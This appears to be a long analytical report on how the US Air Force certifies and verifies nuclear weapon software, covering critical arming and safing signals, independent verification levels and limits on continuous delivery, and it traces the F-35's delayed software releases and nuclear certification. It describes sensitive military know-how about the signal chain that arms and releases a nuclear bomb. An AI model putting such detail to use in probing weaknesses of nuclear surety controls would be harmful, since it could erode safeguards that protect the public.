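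Sandia evaluated three test bombs in two days, using aircraft from Hill Air Force Base in Utah. The series included a captive carry flight, in which the bomb stays attached to the aircraft, so there may have been fewer than three drops. For the first time, the team brought a test bomb to a chosen temperature before an F-35 carried and released it. This allowed engineers to check the bomb against its environmental requirements under the combined effects of temperature and the stresses of flight.

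Sandia reported positive results and said that such tests also help evaluate the F-35's reliability and accuracy. It did not say which software release the Hill aircraft were running. If it was newer than the one certified in 2023, the drops would be the first public evidence that the bomb works with later F-35 software. Even then, a few successful drops would provide almost no information about rare faults in the code that controls arming and release.

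## 2020 to 2026: the Air Force rules on changing nuclear weapon software

The Air Force regulates how developers write, examine and change the code that controls a nuclear weapon, in addition to testing the bomb in flight. The rules are in a Department of the Air Force manual, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software*, dated 11 March 2020. On 9 August 2022 the Air Force revised the manual and added an attachment on continuous delivery, which means releasing software often by largely automating how it is built, tested and deployed.

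The revised manual was in force when the Air Force certified the F-35A in October 2023. But the aircraft's developmental tests had ended in 2020, so examiners may have judged parts of the aircraft against the previous edition, from 2012. A newer edition may now exist. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the manual was being rewritten in June 2025 and was expected to be published later that year.

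Binding requirements in the manual use the word "shall" and carry a tier number, which shows how high in the chain of command a waiver request must go. Sentences with "should" have no tier number and are formally weaker. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because the Safety Center decides whether a programme complies.

### Tracing a command from the pilot to the bomb

A critical signal is an action or message that helps ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe. For a bomb on an aircraft, the Department of the Air Force lists six kinds:

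- *authorize*: someone enters the code for the permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon, or operates a similar device;
- *prearm*: the crew gives its first, reversible consent at the start of a nuclear mission;
- *navigation validation*: the system confirms the target's location before it enables the fuze, and protects the targeting data;
- *arm*: the system readies the weapon so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system;
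- *release*: the weapon separates from the aircraft;
- *safing command*: the crew or the system puts the weapon into a state in which the last irreversible step cannot cause a nuclear detonation.

Every critical signal begins with human intent, meaning an authorised person's action, and ends with a function on the weapon system. Human intent to make the weapon safe is treated as implicit, so the system can send a safing command by itself when it detects a failure. The software must receive two distinct human confirmations that nobody could give by accident before the final release signal. Withdrawing consent must take only one action.

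The Air Force requires software to put safing commands ahead of all other messages, and to try to send one even when the weapon is about to lose power. The reason is that losing a safing command is a safety problem. If the pilot withdraws consent and that message is lost, the bomb stays prearmed against the pilot's wishes. Losing a command to prearm the bomb is only a reliability problem, because the bomb stays safe.

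The programme office must perform a critical signal analysis, which traces each signal from the human action to the weapon. On a fighter, the route might run from a cockpit switch through a display processor, the main computer and a data bus to the equipment that holds the bomb. The analysis should cover the route, every component on it, what each component could do to the signal and what protects the signal.

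A component on the route has an impact on a signal, and so can be critical, only if it is designed to interpret the signal or can alter it in a way that wrongly activates a function or keeps the system from returning to a safe state. The ability to alter the signal does not count if the receiver can verify that the signal is intact and valid. A converter that passes on an encrypted prearm command without being able to read it has no impact, even though every prearm command goes through it.

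Software is nuclear critical if it can affect a critical signal or block a safing command. A program with no nuclear function could therefore qualify if it can corrupt a prearm command. Aircraft mission planning software needs no nuclear safety design certification, because the operator establishes human intent later by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. This exemption would presumably cover the mission planning part of ALIS, the F-35's ground system.

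Several rules protect the signals inside the computer. Developers may not store the pattern that prearms the weapon in a directly usable form. The software may assemble the pattern only after the operator acts, and must overwrite it after sending it. Developers must also choose bit patterns that a memory error is unlikely to produce. The Air Force requires that an error of two flipped bits never turn one valid pattern into another. A Hamming distance of at least three, meaning that any two valid patterns differ in at least three bits, guarantees this.

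Bit patterns offer little protection against another program that writes a valid command into the wrong place. The manual therefore recommends keeping software components out of each other's memory. Developers can put them on separate single-core processors or use an operating system that strictly partitions memory. Putting them on separate cores of one processor is not enough by itself, because the cores generally share memory and cache.

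This analysis is also the starting point for judging a change. The programme office must include it in any impact statement that covers a component on the route of a critical signal, or one that interfaces with such a component. It should be detailed enough to show which signals, if any, a software update may affect. Reviewers at the Safety Center can then use it to check the programme office's opinion that a change is harmless.

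### Three levels of verification

The Safety Center can require any of three levels of verification. From most to least demanding, they are the nuclear safety cross-check analysis, the nuclear safety analysis and technical evaluation ("technical evaluation" below), and nuclear safety regression testing.

| | Cross-check analysis | Technical evaluation | Regression testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
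| Question | Does the software do what the rules require, and nothing that could violate nuclear safety? | Does the software do what the rules require? | Has a change elsewhere affected critical signals? |
| Who does the work | An independent organisation | An independent organisation | The developer, or an organisation the programme office names |
| Search for sabotage | Yes | No | No |
| Test procedures | The team develops its own | The team may use the developer's | The developer's own tests |
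| Tools for building and testing | The team acquires them independently | The team acquires them independently | Shared with the developer |
| What the Safety Center gets | A plan to approve, then a report | A plan to approve, then a report | The results |

The verifying organisation must be independent of the developer in management, finance and technical work. The two must not be in the same company. If both are in government, they must not share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. Anyone who leaves the verification team must wait three years, or the length of the latest release cycle if that is longer, before joining the developer's team. For a programme with yearly releases, the wait would be three years.

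The verifiers must also keep their methods and plans secret from the developer, and their fault reports should not reveal which procedure found the fault. The Air Force does not explain why, but the secrecy probably keeps developers from writing code merely to pass known tests and makes it harder for a saboteur to hide something from the verifiers.

Only the cross-check team assumes that someone may have planted a fault on purpose. It must devise its own checks for sabotage and unintended functions, and protect its work from tampering. Evaluators at the middle level assume that any faults are accidental. If either team finds what looks like sabotage, it must report it directly to the Safety Center.

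Both independent teams should finish by rebuilding the software from its source code and comparing the result, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered. A match shows that the delivered program came from the code they examined. It does not rule out a corrupted compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine code), because the teams and the developer should use the same tools and would get the same corrupted result. To address this risk, the Air Force requires developers to acquire such tools in a way that prevents malicious insertions, for example through blind buys that do not reveal the nuclear use.

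Regression testing relies much more on the developer, who must run every existing qualification test of three kinds. The first checks that critical signals operate only when authorised, and the second checks that safing commands always work. The third covers the interfaces between the updated software and any software that would need one of the two independent examinations. The Department of the Air Force wants these tests to focus on interfaces because tests of the whole system may miss errors at lower levels. The final run must use hardware equivalent to the production aircraft's, but the independent teams may use an emulation if they can show it is equivalent.

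A passed regression test is weaker evidence than a passed cross-check, because the developer both writes and runs the tests, and because they cover only the interactions that someone thought to test. The Air Force limits this weakness by allowing regression testing on its own only when the nuclear code is unchanged and the Safety Center has independently judged that the other software changes are unlikely to affect it.

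### Which level applies after a change

The Safety Center chooses the level using guidelines worded with "should" throughout. A change should get cross-check analysis if it affects software that initiates, impacts or validates a critical signal, or any software that runs in the same memory partition as nuclear critical software, whatever its purpose. So should a change to software that is solely responsible for the weapon's security, with no human involved, unless an agency such as the National Security Agency has approved that software.

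Technical evaluation covers a wider circle of supporting software:

- software that carries targeting data within the aircraft;
- software that provides navigation information;
- certain software for testing the weapon system's components;
- software written specially for the weapon system that carries critical signals without affecting them.

Navigation sources may not need technical evaluation if the aircraft combines at least two independent ones that work on different physical principles, such as an inertial system and a radar. The program that merges their data would most likely still need a full cross-check, because an error in it could affect navigation validation.

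A new build can trigger an examination even when no one edits the source code. If developers rebuild nuclear critical software with changed tools or move it to a different processor, the software should undergo cross-check analysis again, focused on what the tools or processor changed. If they rebuild it with the same tools because something else in the release changed, regression testing should be enough, as long as they also provide evidence that the nuclear critical software is identical to the certified version, perhaps by comparing intermediate stages of the build.

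The guidelines overlap in places. They list software that carries critical signals without interpreting them under technical evaluation if it was written for the weapon system, but they list an update to a protected component of this kind under regression testing. One plausible reading is that such software needs an independent evaluation the first time and only regression tests after small changes, but the Safety Center makes the final decision.

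Small edits to nuclear critical code can take a lot of work to certify. When a modification needs a cross-check, the team must analyse both the modification and every component that interfaces with the modified software. Different parts of a large release may need different levels of evaluation. The Safety Center can also require regression tests because of the combined changes in several releases, even if no single change seemed important.

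### The steps for a modification

A software change goes through the same four phases as a new aircraft: identification, execution, fielding and sustainment. The identification phase opens with the impact statement, in which the programme office lists what the change affects. Under the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF) Appendix B*, part of an older edition of the compatibility standard, the offices that control each part of the certification review every certification process, including any that the statement does not list.

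In the execution phase, the programme office carries out the certification requirements plan. The plan lists only the parts of design certification that the change affects, which may be fewer than all four. According to the same U.S. Air Force appendix, new operational certification is generally necessary if a change gives a unit new or significantly modified procedures or support equipment. It would normally be unnecessary if the unit needs no new training or inspection. Most updates to internal code would therefore not require another initial inspection of the squadrons, even when engineers have to do a lot of verification.

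The fielding phase begins when the Nuclear Weapons Center issues its summary of the completed certification. The program manager recommends release, and the command that flies the aircraft authorises the release with any restrictions it considers necessary. Units then receive the change through a time compliance technical order, an instruction to modify equipment within a set period.

The U.S. Air Force also allows the release of a modified item before its nuclear certification is complete, for example for training or for conventional missions only. An urgent repair for conventional combat on a dual-role aircraft therefore does not have to wait for the nuclear authorities. The exception does not cover nuclear operations, so a squadron that installed such a release on all its aircraft would presumably have to reload certified software, or wait for certification, before those aircraft could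 serve in the nuclear role.

In the sustainment phase, the certifying offices use inspection results, deficiency reports and safety reports to monitor fielded systems until the next modification restarts the process.

### Complete releases and fixed code

Developers can deliver software in increments during development, but they cannot have it certified that way. The programme office may submit a final configuration only when it meets every nuclear surety requirement or has approved deviations for those it does not meet. The office should not submit a "partial" release with a known defect and promise to fix it in the next one. Afterwards, it must field only certified configurations. This rule refers to the certification instruction, so it presumably allows the conventional-only exception.

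The Safety Center does not certify individual components of nuclear critical software. The Department of the Air Force explains that critical components interact with each other and with non-critical software, and that a component that is safe by itself may become unsafe when it shares a processor or memory partition with others.

Under the same manual, programme offices are to list verified components separately on the Master Nuclear Certification List where possible. The two rules are compatible if the list records which components passed and the approval applies to the complete set. Separate entries make it easier to see why the list changed, because an application that mixes certified and uncertified components may change for reasons unrelated to nuclear safety.

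Once certified, the code must stay the same. Developers must design software that cannot modify its own instructions or those of any other application. Program memory must be read-only, and memory that holds variables must not be executable. At start-up, the system must check that it is loading only trusted applications. If it detects an unauthorised change to the program while running, it must return to a safe state and stop all critical signals.

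The Air Force also says the build "should" be reproducible, so that the same source code and tools produce the same program every time. A related clause requires the software to use the same static memory map every time it runs. Just-in-time compilation, which translates parts of a program while it is running, is "not acceptable" because the executable can vary between runs. Without reproducible builds, the verifiers could not tell a harmless difference from a planted one by comparing programs bit for bit.

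Software that cancels critical signals or issues safing commands also may not use methods that make the order of execution unpredictable, including algorithms with random execution. This is because verifiers have to show that the software will meet its deadlines under the worst conditions.

Under these rules, the Air Force counts scripts, configuration files, external parameters and data files as software if they affect what the weapon system does. A programme office therefore cannot avoid the rules by moving a function from the program into a data file. The definition also covers programmable logic chips and would probably include a file of model weights.

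### Where continuous delivery is allowed

The August 2022 attachment addresses programmes that want to update a nuclear aircraft often. Programme offices may still develop nuclear critical software with agile methods, but they "cannot" deliver it for operational use through continuous delivery.

The reason is that continuous delivery lacks an independent check. As the Department of the Air Force describes it, a release is ready once it has passed the developer's tests, the automated tests in the release process and any further verification by the programme office. The Air Force says that assuming these tests are enough for nuclear critical software would go against the Pentagon's surety directive. Delivering software straight to operational commands would also bypass the independent verifiers and the offices that oversee certification. According to the attachment, aviation authorities in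 the United States and Europe and the US nuclear power regulator also use independent verification.

This objection concerns who approves a release. Nothing in the attachment stops a programme from fielding new nuclear critical software every six months if the independent team and the certifying offices can finish their work in that time. Pentagon policy is similar for programmes on its software acquisition pathway. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, they must deliver new capabilities at least once a year after the first release, but all standards for safety-critical software still apply.

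Another clause extends the ban beyond "nuclear critical software" to any software that needs a cross-check analysis or a technical evaluation, which would include much navigation and targeting software. All other software may be eligible for continuous delivery under the following conditions.

| Condition | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Separate nuclear critical software by processor or by strict memory partitions | should |
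| Send it no data or commands from continuously delivered software | should |
| Let it push out status information automatically, over a one-way link | should |
| Encrypt critical signals outside it, and give other software no means to decrypt them | should |
| Have the independent organisation confirm that the other software cannot affect it | shall |
| Define a release process that protects it, with the Safety Center's approval | should |
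| Have the independent organisation review the release process | shall |
| Focus regression tests on interfaces and shared hardware | shall |
| Run these tests automatically on every release | shall |
| Have the independent organisation check the regression testing process | shall |

The first release must still go through the whole design certification process, and so must any later change to the nuclear critical software.

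The Air Force mostly uses "should" for the design conditions and "shall" for the checks on them, so a programme could in principle propose a different design. The independent organisation would still have to confirm that the other software cannot affect the nuclear critical part, and the Air Force tells it to look for the features of the recommended design: no input to the nuclear critical software, one-way transfers and no ability to decrypt critical signals. A different design would therefore be hard to justify.

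One-way data flow is probably the most difficult condition to meet. Nuclear critical software may report its status to the rest of the aircraft but may not accept requests for it, because a request is itself an input. An ordinary data bus with a controller managing the traffic does not count as one-way. The aircraft presumably gives a guided bomb position and target data, and if continuously delivered software supplies them, the design breaks the rule. The programme office would have to include navigation and targeting in the certified software, which leaves less software that it can update freely. Meeting the condition could be expensive on an existing aircraft whose functions already exchange data in both directions. The Air Force does not name the F-35 or any other aircraft as an example of compliance.

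The final automatic regression tests also need hardware equivalent to the aircraft's, and a programme must have enough of it to test every release. If the tests take too long, the Air Force tells programmes to add resources rather than shorten the tests to meet a release date. The independent organisation reviews the overall test process for each version of the nuclear critical software but need not review every later change to the tests, so the developer has some freedom over tests meant to catch its own mistakes.

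If the Safety Center and the independent organisation agree that the design fits the framework, the Safety Center "should" allow regular updates without nuclear safety design certification for each one. This applies only to that part of the certification, so an update that changed a loading procedure or the electrical connection to the bomb could still need approval from the other authorities.

The Safety Center also reserves the right to require a new cross-check or technical evaluation of unchanged nuclear critical software because of accumulated changes around it. It does not specify how many releases would trigger this. The policy makes technical sense because many small updates can together alter timing and data traffic in ways that none would alone. However, a programme office with permission for continuous delivery may still face a full examination.

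### Four invented changes

The changes below are invented, and the classifications are the author's reading of the manual, not rulings by the Safety Center.

A developer might leave the weapon control code untouched but build it with a new compiler. The code is nuclear critical because it initiates critical signals, so changing the tool should trigger a cross-check analysis, focused on how the new compiler alters the resulting program. The analysis could be quick if the output were identical to the certified version, but a newer compiler often arranges instructions differently. Although the change adds no function and looks trivial to a programmer, it belongs in the most demanding category and cannot be delivered continuously.

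A new layout for the screen that shows the bomb's status is harder to classify. If the screen also has the buttons for prearm consent, its software helps start a critical signal and should get a cross-check. The Air Force also has specific rules for these screens. For instance, a label may appear beside a button only if the button works, and repeating the same press must not change "lock" to "unlock". If the screen only displays information it receives over a one-way link, regression testing may be enough. But if its software also detects faults in the weapon system, the change could need a technical evaluation.

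The checks needed for a new radar mode on a processor shared with weapon control depend mainly on how the processor divides its memory. If the mode shares a partition with nuclear critical software, or the processor has no partitions, the radar software should get a cross-check even if it has no connection with the bomb. Regression testing would probably be enough if the radar software runs in a strictly separate partition. A mode that helps calculate the aircraft's position for the weapon would normally need a technical evaluation, as navigation software does. Continuous delivery would be possible only for a mode that sends nothing to the nuclear critical software.

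The threat library, a data file that the aircraft uses to recognise enemy radars, is the best candidate for continuous delivery. It still counts as software because it affects what the aircraft does. But if the program that reads it has its own partition and sends no data to the nuclear critical side, the programme office could issue new libraries as often as it liked, with automatic regression tests each time. On an aircraft without that separation, each new library would need an impact statement and probably regression tests ordered by the Safety Center for that update. If that program shared memory with weapon control, a corrupt entry in the library might disturb a critical signal, and a cross-check would be the safer classification.

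## 2020 to 2026: what the F-35 software releases delivered

The lighter levels of nuclear verification make sense only if developers can change one part of the software without affecting the rest. Public test records give some idea of how well the F-35's developers manage this. Most of the evidence comes from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Both report on the aircraft's software as a whole, not separately on its nuclear functions.

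### Three releases for the older computers

Squadrons received the TR-2 releases 30R06 and 30R07 in 2021 and 2022. The next release, 30R08, was still in testing when fiscal 2025 ended on 30 September 2025. DOT&E compared the three releases in its fiscal 2025 chapter.

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterations planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Iterations needed | 7 | 8 | at least 13 |
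| First developmental test flight | August 2020 | April 2021 | December 2021 |
| First operational test flight | October 2020 | January 2022 | March 2022 |
| Planned release to squadrons | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Actual release to squadrons | September 2021 | May 2022 | none by September 2025 |
| Months from first test flight to release | 13 | 13 | over 45 |
| All planned capabilities delivered? | Yes | No | No |

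None of the three releases was both on time and complete. 30R06 included everything the programme had planned but came five months late. 30R07 came out in the planned month, but it took eight iterations instead of three and lacked some capabilities. By September 2025, 30R08 was two and a half years late, and DOT&E already knew that it would also lack some planned capabilities.

Release 30R07 came eight months after 30R06, fairly close to the six-month pace that people often attribute to C2D2. Squadrons then went at least 40 months without another 30-series release. DOT&E's fiscal 2024 chapter, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, still acknowledged that combat units were getting software more often than during the aircraft's original development phase.

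According to the same chapter, an R in the version number marks software for development and flight testing, while the version squadrons receive has a P, as in 30P07. An entry on the Master Nuclear Certification List would presumably use the P number.

The actual dates also make it more likely that the F-35As in the September 2021 Tonopah demonstration were running 30R06. Squadrons began receiving it that month, and operational testers did not fly 30R07 until January 2022.

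### The long testing of 30R08

The programme intended 30R08 to be the last release for TR-2 aircraft. In February 2023, a month before the release was planned, DOT&E approved only four weapon events from the test plan because the final software, the test instruments and the modified aircraft were not ready. DOT&E approved more events in October, and the operational test team completed four mission trials in close air support (attacks near friendly ground troops).

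In February 2024 the team stopped testing, citing the software's poor stability and two deficiencies in Category I, the most severe class. The team resumed limited testing in October 2024 and completed one event with a guided bomb. For most of the following year, according to DOT&E, 30R08 was still predominantly unusable for further operational tests. Dedicated operational tests began only in September 2025, during the large exercise GRAY FLAG. By then the testers had seen better stability in the newest version.

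Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) applied the phrase "predominately unusable" to TR-3, but DOT&E had written it about 30R08, a 30-series release. The difference matters because the Dutch nuclear F-35s were using 30-series software, and the first certified American ones almost certainly were too.

Part of the delay came from maintaining two lines of software at once. In the fiscal 2024 chapter, DOT&E concluded that the programme could not fix the 30-series while developing the 40-series for TR-3. Most of the developmental test aircraft already had TR-3 computers, so the operational test team spent much of its time helping the developers find faults in 30R08 instead of evaluating a finished product.

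### Functions that stopped working

In fiscal 2025, the operational test team wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in Category I. Many of the 17 concerned regressions, which are faults in capabilities that had worked in earlier versions of the software. DOT&E took the reports as a sign that integration and regression testing had been inadequate.

It had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. Between March and May 2024 the team reported four Category I deficiencies, many of which also affected functions that had worked before. The programme then sent at least three more software iterations to flight test, and the problem continued.

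A function can fail even though nobody has edited its code, because new code elsewhere may take processor time or memory that the function needs, or change the data it reads. An iteration meant to fix one fault may introduce another in the same way. DOT&E did not publish the causes of the faults in 30R08, so it is unclear how many arose this way.

When 30R08 reached the operational testers, functions that had worked before were failing. Either the developer's tests had missed those faults or the programme had passed on faults it knew about. In both cases, the developer's completed tests were poor evidence that the older functions still worked. Such regressions give certifiers less reason to trust the developer's own regression tests, which are all that the Safety Center requires for some changes.

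The findings do not show how often a change breaks something, because DOT&E did not publish the number of functions tested or the exact number of regressions among the 17 reports. The software was also unfinished, and the testers found these faults before any squadron received it. DOT&E did not link any of the reports to the nuclear role. If the F-35's designers kept the nuclear critical software in a strictly separate partition, a regression in the radar, for example, would be weak evidence of a fault in that software. The certifying offices would still need proof of the separation, because the other software's record gives them little reason to assume it.

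DOT&E warned in its fiscal 2024 chapter that more frequent releases were also straining the independent teams that test resistance to cyberattack, and that squadrons would receive capabilities those teams had not fully tested. The next year the F-35 team carried out three of its nine planned cyber tests, mainly because it had lost staff. Other organisations are responsible for nuclear verification, but they also depend on independent specialists, and a shortage would slow every release that needs a full examination.

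Experience in service is a weak substitute for these tests. When the F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight. ALIS, the maintenance system, does not log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them. Only proprietary tools used by the contractor's engineers can identify them. A release with few recorded resets may therefore be less stable than it looks. DOT&E has recommended that ODIN, the successor to ALIS, record resets automatically.

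### The move to TR-3

Version 40R01 was supposed to reproduce the capabilities of 30R07 on the TR-3 computers, and 40R02 would add those of 30R08. Lockheed Martin planned to deliver the first TR-3 aircraft, from production Lot 15, in July 2023.

The software did not work satisfactorily on the new computers, and the services refused to take the aircraft. Lockheed Martin kept building them and put them in long-term parking. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) describes a main processor with an immature design, whose supplier delivered too few units, late and with defects. It also describes problems in testing. Test pilots found that the software did not start reliably, and the radar and cockpit displays had problems on the ground and in flight. Programme officials considered the processor fully mature by July 2025 but did not expect a new missile-warning sensor system to be complete until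 2026.

The programme proposed to deliver aircraft with "truncated" software first to end the halt. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the partner countries had agreed on the criteria by April 2024, and Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, then head of the programme, said a fully combat-capable release could follow more than a year after the truncated one. The developers made the software more stable by disabling combat functions that TR-2 aircraft already had.

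Deliveries resumed in July 2024, a year late. The Air Force accepted the first two aircraft with version 40R01.351, an interim test build good enough for training. The programme was concerned about having more than 100 aircraft parked on Lockheed Martin's sites. It withheld about $5 million for each aircraft that could not fight, and would pay part of this when the company met criteria such as showing that the weapons worked. A later build gave pilots "robust" training software, Rosenberg reported for Janes in *Lockheed Martin F-35s delivered with ‘robust' TR-3 training software*, but that build was still not fit for combat.

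The number of aircraft with restricted software grew quickly. DOT&E reports that 41 TR-3 aircraft had been delivered by the end of September 2024 and 158 a year later, but GAO reports that the programme had already accepted 174 by May 2025. DOT&E probably counted only American aircraft. Its figures show the American fleet growing by 163 aircraft between the resumption of deliveries and September 2025, which is close to 158. GAO's total may include aircraft for other countries.

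Lockheed Martin was more optimistic about the software than the testers were. At the Paris Air Show in June 2025, an executive said the company believed the TR-3 software was stable enough to support combat capabilities. According to Breaking Defense (2025), one capability remained to be validated, and final approval was up to the government. The programme planned to start installing software with limited combat capability that July.

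At the end of September 2025, however, DOT&E reported that the American services had still received no combat-capable TR-3 aircraft. The programme office had judged both 40R01 and 40R02 unsuitable for operational testing. The testers now expected to begin with 40R03, rather than 40R02 as they had planned a year earlier. In a report that same month, GAO said combat-capable deliveries would start in 2026, about three years behind schedule.

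In June 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* stated that the newer jets still could not fly in combat. At a Senate hearing on 23 June, Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, Schmidt's successor, described TR-3 as "mission capable", according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026). Both statements can be true, since an aircraft counts as mission capable if it can fly and perform at least one of its assigned missions.

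But in GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), Air Force officials blamed the fall in readiness in fiscal 2025 partly on new aircraft that were "non-mission capable due to software delays", and also on scarce parts and corrosion. Later updates may have improved the aircraft's status, although Masiello did not mention any.

Older aircraft are now moving to the new computers as well. Satam (2026) reported in *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* that a Navy depot had converted its first F-35Bs from TR-2 to TR-3. Moving existing functions to the TR-3 computers caused years of faults on the F-35. Although the F-35B has no nuclear role, this history supports the Air Force's guideline that nuclear critical software should get a new cross-check analysis when it moves to a different processor.

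### Block 4's cost and scope

In 2018 the programme planned to deliver 66 Block 4 capabilities by 2026. The estimated cost rose from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021. GAO puts the overrun at more than $6 billion, slightly more than the difference between these rounded estimates. The Pentagon had not updated the 2021 estimate when GAO published its report in September 2025, so the real overrun may be larger.

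The programme first extended the completion date to 2029. It now expects to finish a smaller Block 4 in 2031 at the earliest, five years later than originally planned for the full version. The smaller version leaves out capabilities that need an upgraded engine, which the programme has postponed to a later effort, and others that the services no longer want. An independent review in 2024 had concluded that many of the original capabilities would not reach the fleet until the mid-2030s, partly for technical reasons. In May 2025 the programme still could not give GAO an approved list of the capabilities that remained in Block 4.

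GAO attributed the growth in cost to expanded scope, development delays, upgrades to test facilities and the lack of a sound business case, so software faults were only part of the problem. The estimate for acquiring the whole F-35 fleet also rose, from $485 billion to $536 billion. American Machinist's *Pentagon Projects 10% Rise in F-35 Program Cost* lists software and technology updates among several reasons for the increase but gives no separate figure for Block 4.

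By June 2026 the programme had settled on 55 capabilities, according to *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* (Masiello, 2026). Masiello told senators that the programme had fielded 22 of the original requirements, including seven in "last year's upgrade", and planned to add six in the summer of 2026. If all 22 count towards the 55, squadrons had 40% of the reduced package in 2026, the year in which the programme had once planned to finish the full package.

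The seven capabilities seem inconsistent with DOT&E's finding that the programme fielded no new combat capability in fiscal 2025. The upgrade may have come in the last three months of 2025, after the fiscal year ended, or DOT&E may not have counted its contents as combat capabilities. Masiello did not name the releases, so it is unclear from his testimony whether 30R08 has reached squadrons and which software the summer upgrade contained.

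### The programme's answer

The programme office has not disputed that its software was late. Responding to DOT&E's fiscal 2024 chapter in early 2025, Schmidt pointed to what the restricted aircraft could do, saying that Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 100 TR-3 aircraft, all with software that let pilots train, including for combat (Air Force Times, *Key tests for latest F-35s will begin in 2026*, 2025).

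Masiello went further in June 2026 and acknowledged that for years the software's complexity had exceeded the programme's capacity to integrate and test it. This agrees with DOT&E's explanation of the regressions. He promised to expand that capacity and to change how the programme develops and tests software. The programme had already redirected more than $100 million to improve Lockheed Martin's software laboratories, using delivery bonuses that the company had failed to earn.

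Masiello also plans to replace "event-driven" releases, which come out when the work is ready, with releases at predictable times. Fixed dates would help independent verifiers plan their work. They would also force the programme to leave out whatever is not ready, as it did with 30R07. The safety risk is that the programme might shorten the tests instead, contrary to the Air Force's rules on continuous delivery.

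Air Force officials have since cited the aircraft's performance in the Middle East. In September 2026, Major General Brian Laidlaw said that the F-35 had shown how well it can perform in combat "when properly resourced", according to Military Times' *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (2026). He added that the war had shortened the certification of new weapons, which normally takes months or years. Success in combat is good evidence that the software on the deployed aircraft works, but it does not address DOT&E's criticism of versions still in testing. The officials did not explain which certification steps had become faster, so their account gives little indication of how quickly the nuclear authorities could approve a change.

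Outsiders have less information about the programme's progress than in 2025. GAO completed its annual audit of F-35 production and modernisation on 25 June 2026, but the Pentagon decided that the report contained controlled unclassified information and blocked its release. According to South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026), only the title is public, although the four defence committees in Congress received the full text. GAO has audited the programme every year since 2005 and had never had to withhold one of these reports before. GAO's *F-35 Program*, published in November 2026, concerns spare parts.

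## Since October 2023: keeping a certified aircraft certified as its software changes

Squadrons began receiving newer F-35A software before the Air Force had finished approving the first version for the nuclear role. That version was 30P06.041-US, part of the 30-series software for TR-2 computers, according to the U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024), a partly redacted review of how the Air Force certified three aircraft for the B61-12. Squadrons began receiving 30P06 in September 2021 and the next release, 30P07, in May 2022. The Air Force completed the F-35A's design certification on 29 September 2022 and the full certification on 12 October 2023.

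The version number comes from the independent verifiers, who wrote in their final report that this release would deliver the initial capability. The title of the certification letter mentions only the aircraft and the bomb, so the Air Force may have accepted a slightly different version. DOT&E lists a later iteration, 30R06.042, so ordinary squadrons may have received newer software than the verifiers examined.

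### The F-15E and B-2 as comparisons

The Inspector General also reviewed the F-15E fighter and the B-2 bomber, which had both carried older nuclear bombs. The Nuclear Weapons Center approved each aircraft for the B61-12 with a specific software release.

| | F-15E | B-2 | F-35A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software release | 8.0.1N | P6.2.1 | 30P06.041-US |
| Date of certification requirements plan | 13 July 2018 | 6 December 2019 | 12 March 2018 |
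| Design certification | 22 April 2022 | 8 July 2022 | 29 September 2022 |
| Full months from plan to design certification | 45 | 31 | 54 |
| Operational certification | 3 August 2022 | Not yet when the review ended in 2023 | 12 October 2023 |

These intervals may understate how long the whole effort took, because a plan can be a revision of an earlier one. The F-35A plan's control number, NWC200708001, seems to contain the date August 2007. The control numbers of the F-15E and B-2 plans seem to contain June 2017 and August 2015, respectively.

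The intervals are also a poor guide to routine software updates, because all three aircraft were getting a new bomb along with the new software. Once the Air Force has approved the bomb on an aircraft, engineers should not have to repeat most of the drop tests for each software release. The U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General gives only one release for each aircraft, so the time between successive nuclear software releases is unknown. The review did not cover the F-16, which is also authorised to carry nuclear weapons.

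The F-15E took just over three months to go from design certification to operational certification, while the F-35A took more than twelve. A likely reason is that F-15E units already had a nuclear mission, whereas the first F-35A unit had to prepare for the role on a new type of aircraft. Later F-35A software releases should need less time for this step, or none if they do not change the unit's procedures or equipment.

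### Three strategies and their costs

The Air Force can keep its nuclear aircraft on a certified software release, certify selected newer releases, or isolate the nuclear-critical software and update everything else after regression tests.

| Cost | Hold | Certify again | Isolate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Nuclear aircraft go without new functions and repairs | They get updates late and skip some releases | They get most updates with the rest of the fleet |
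| Money | Little at first, then the cost of supporting old software | Independent verification of each selected release | A costly design or redesign, then cheaper tests |
| Time | No certification work until the hold ends | Probably many months per selected release | A long first certification, then short tests |
| Assurance | The software is exactly what the examiners approved, but its known faults remain | As good as the verifiers' access to the software | Depends on proof that other software cannot affect the nuclear part |

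### Holding aircraft on the certified release

In its first years, this strategy would have sacrificed little of the F-35A's capability, because the software for TR-2 aircraft hardly advanced. Squadrons received no new 30-series release between May 2022 and September 2025, so a nuclear squadron that stayed on 30P06 was only one release behind. The loss grows as soon as the rest of the fleet gets better software. The programme would also have to support the old release, although DOT&E found that it was already struggling to repair the 30-series while developing the 40-series.

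A squadron might not have to keep all its aircraft on the older, certified release. NATO's dual-capable aircraft are available for nuclear roles "at various levels of readiness", according to a description quoted by the Arms Control Association. With enough warning, a unit could fly conventional missions on newer software and reload the certified release before nuclear duty. Its pilots would have to stay proficient with both versions, and its mechanics would have to check every reload. Whether any F-35A unit works this way is not public.

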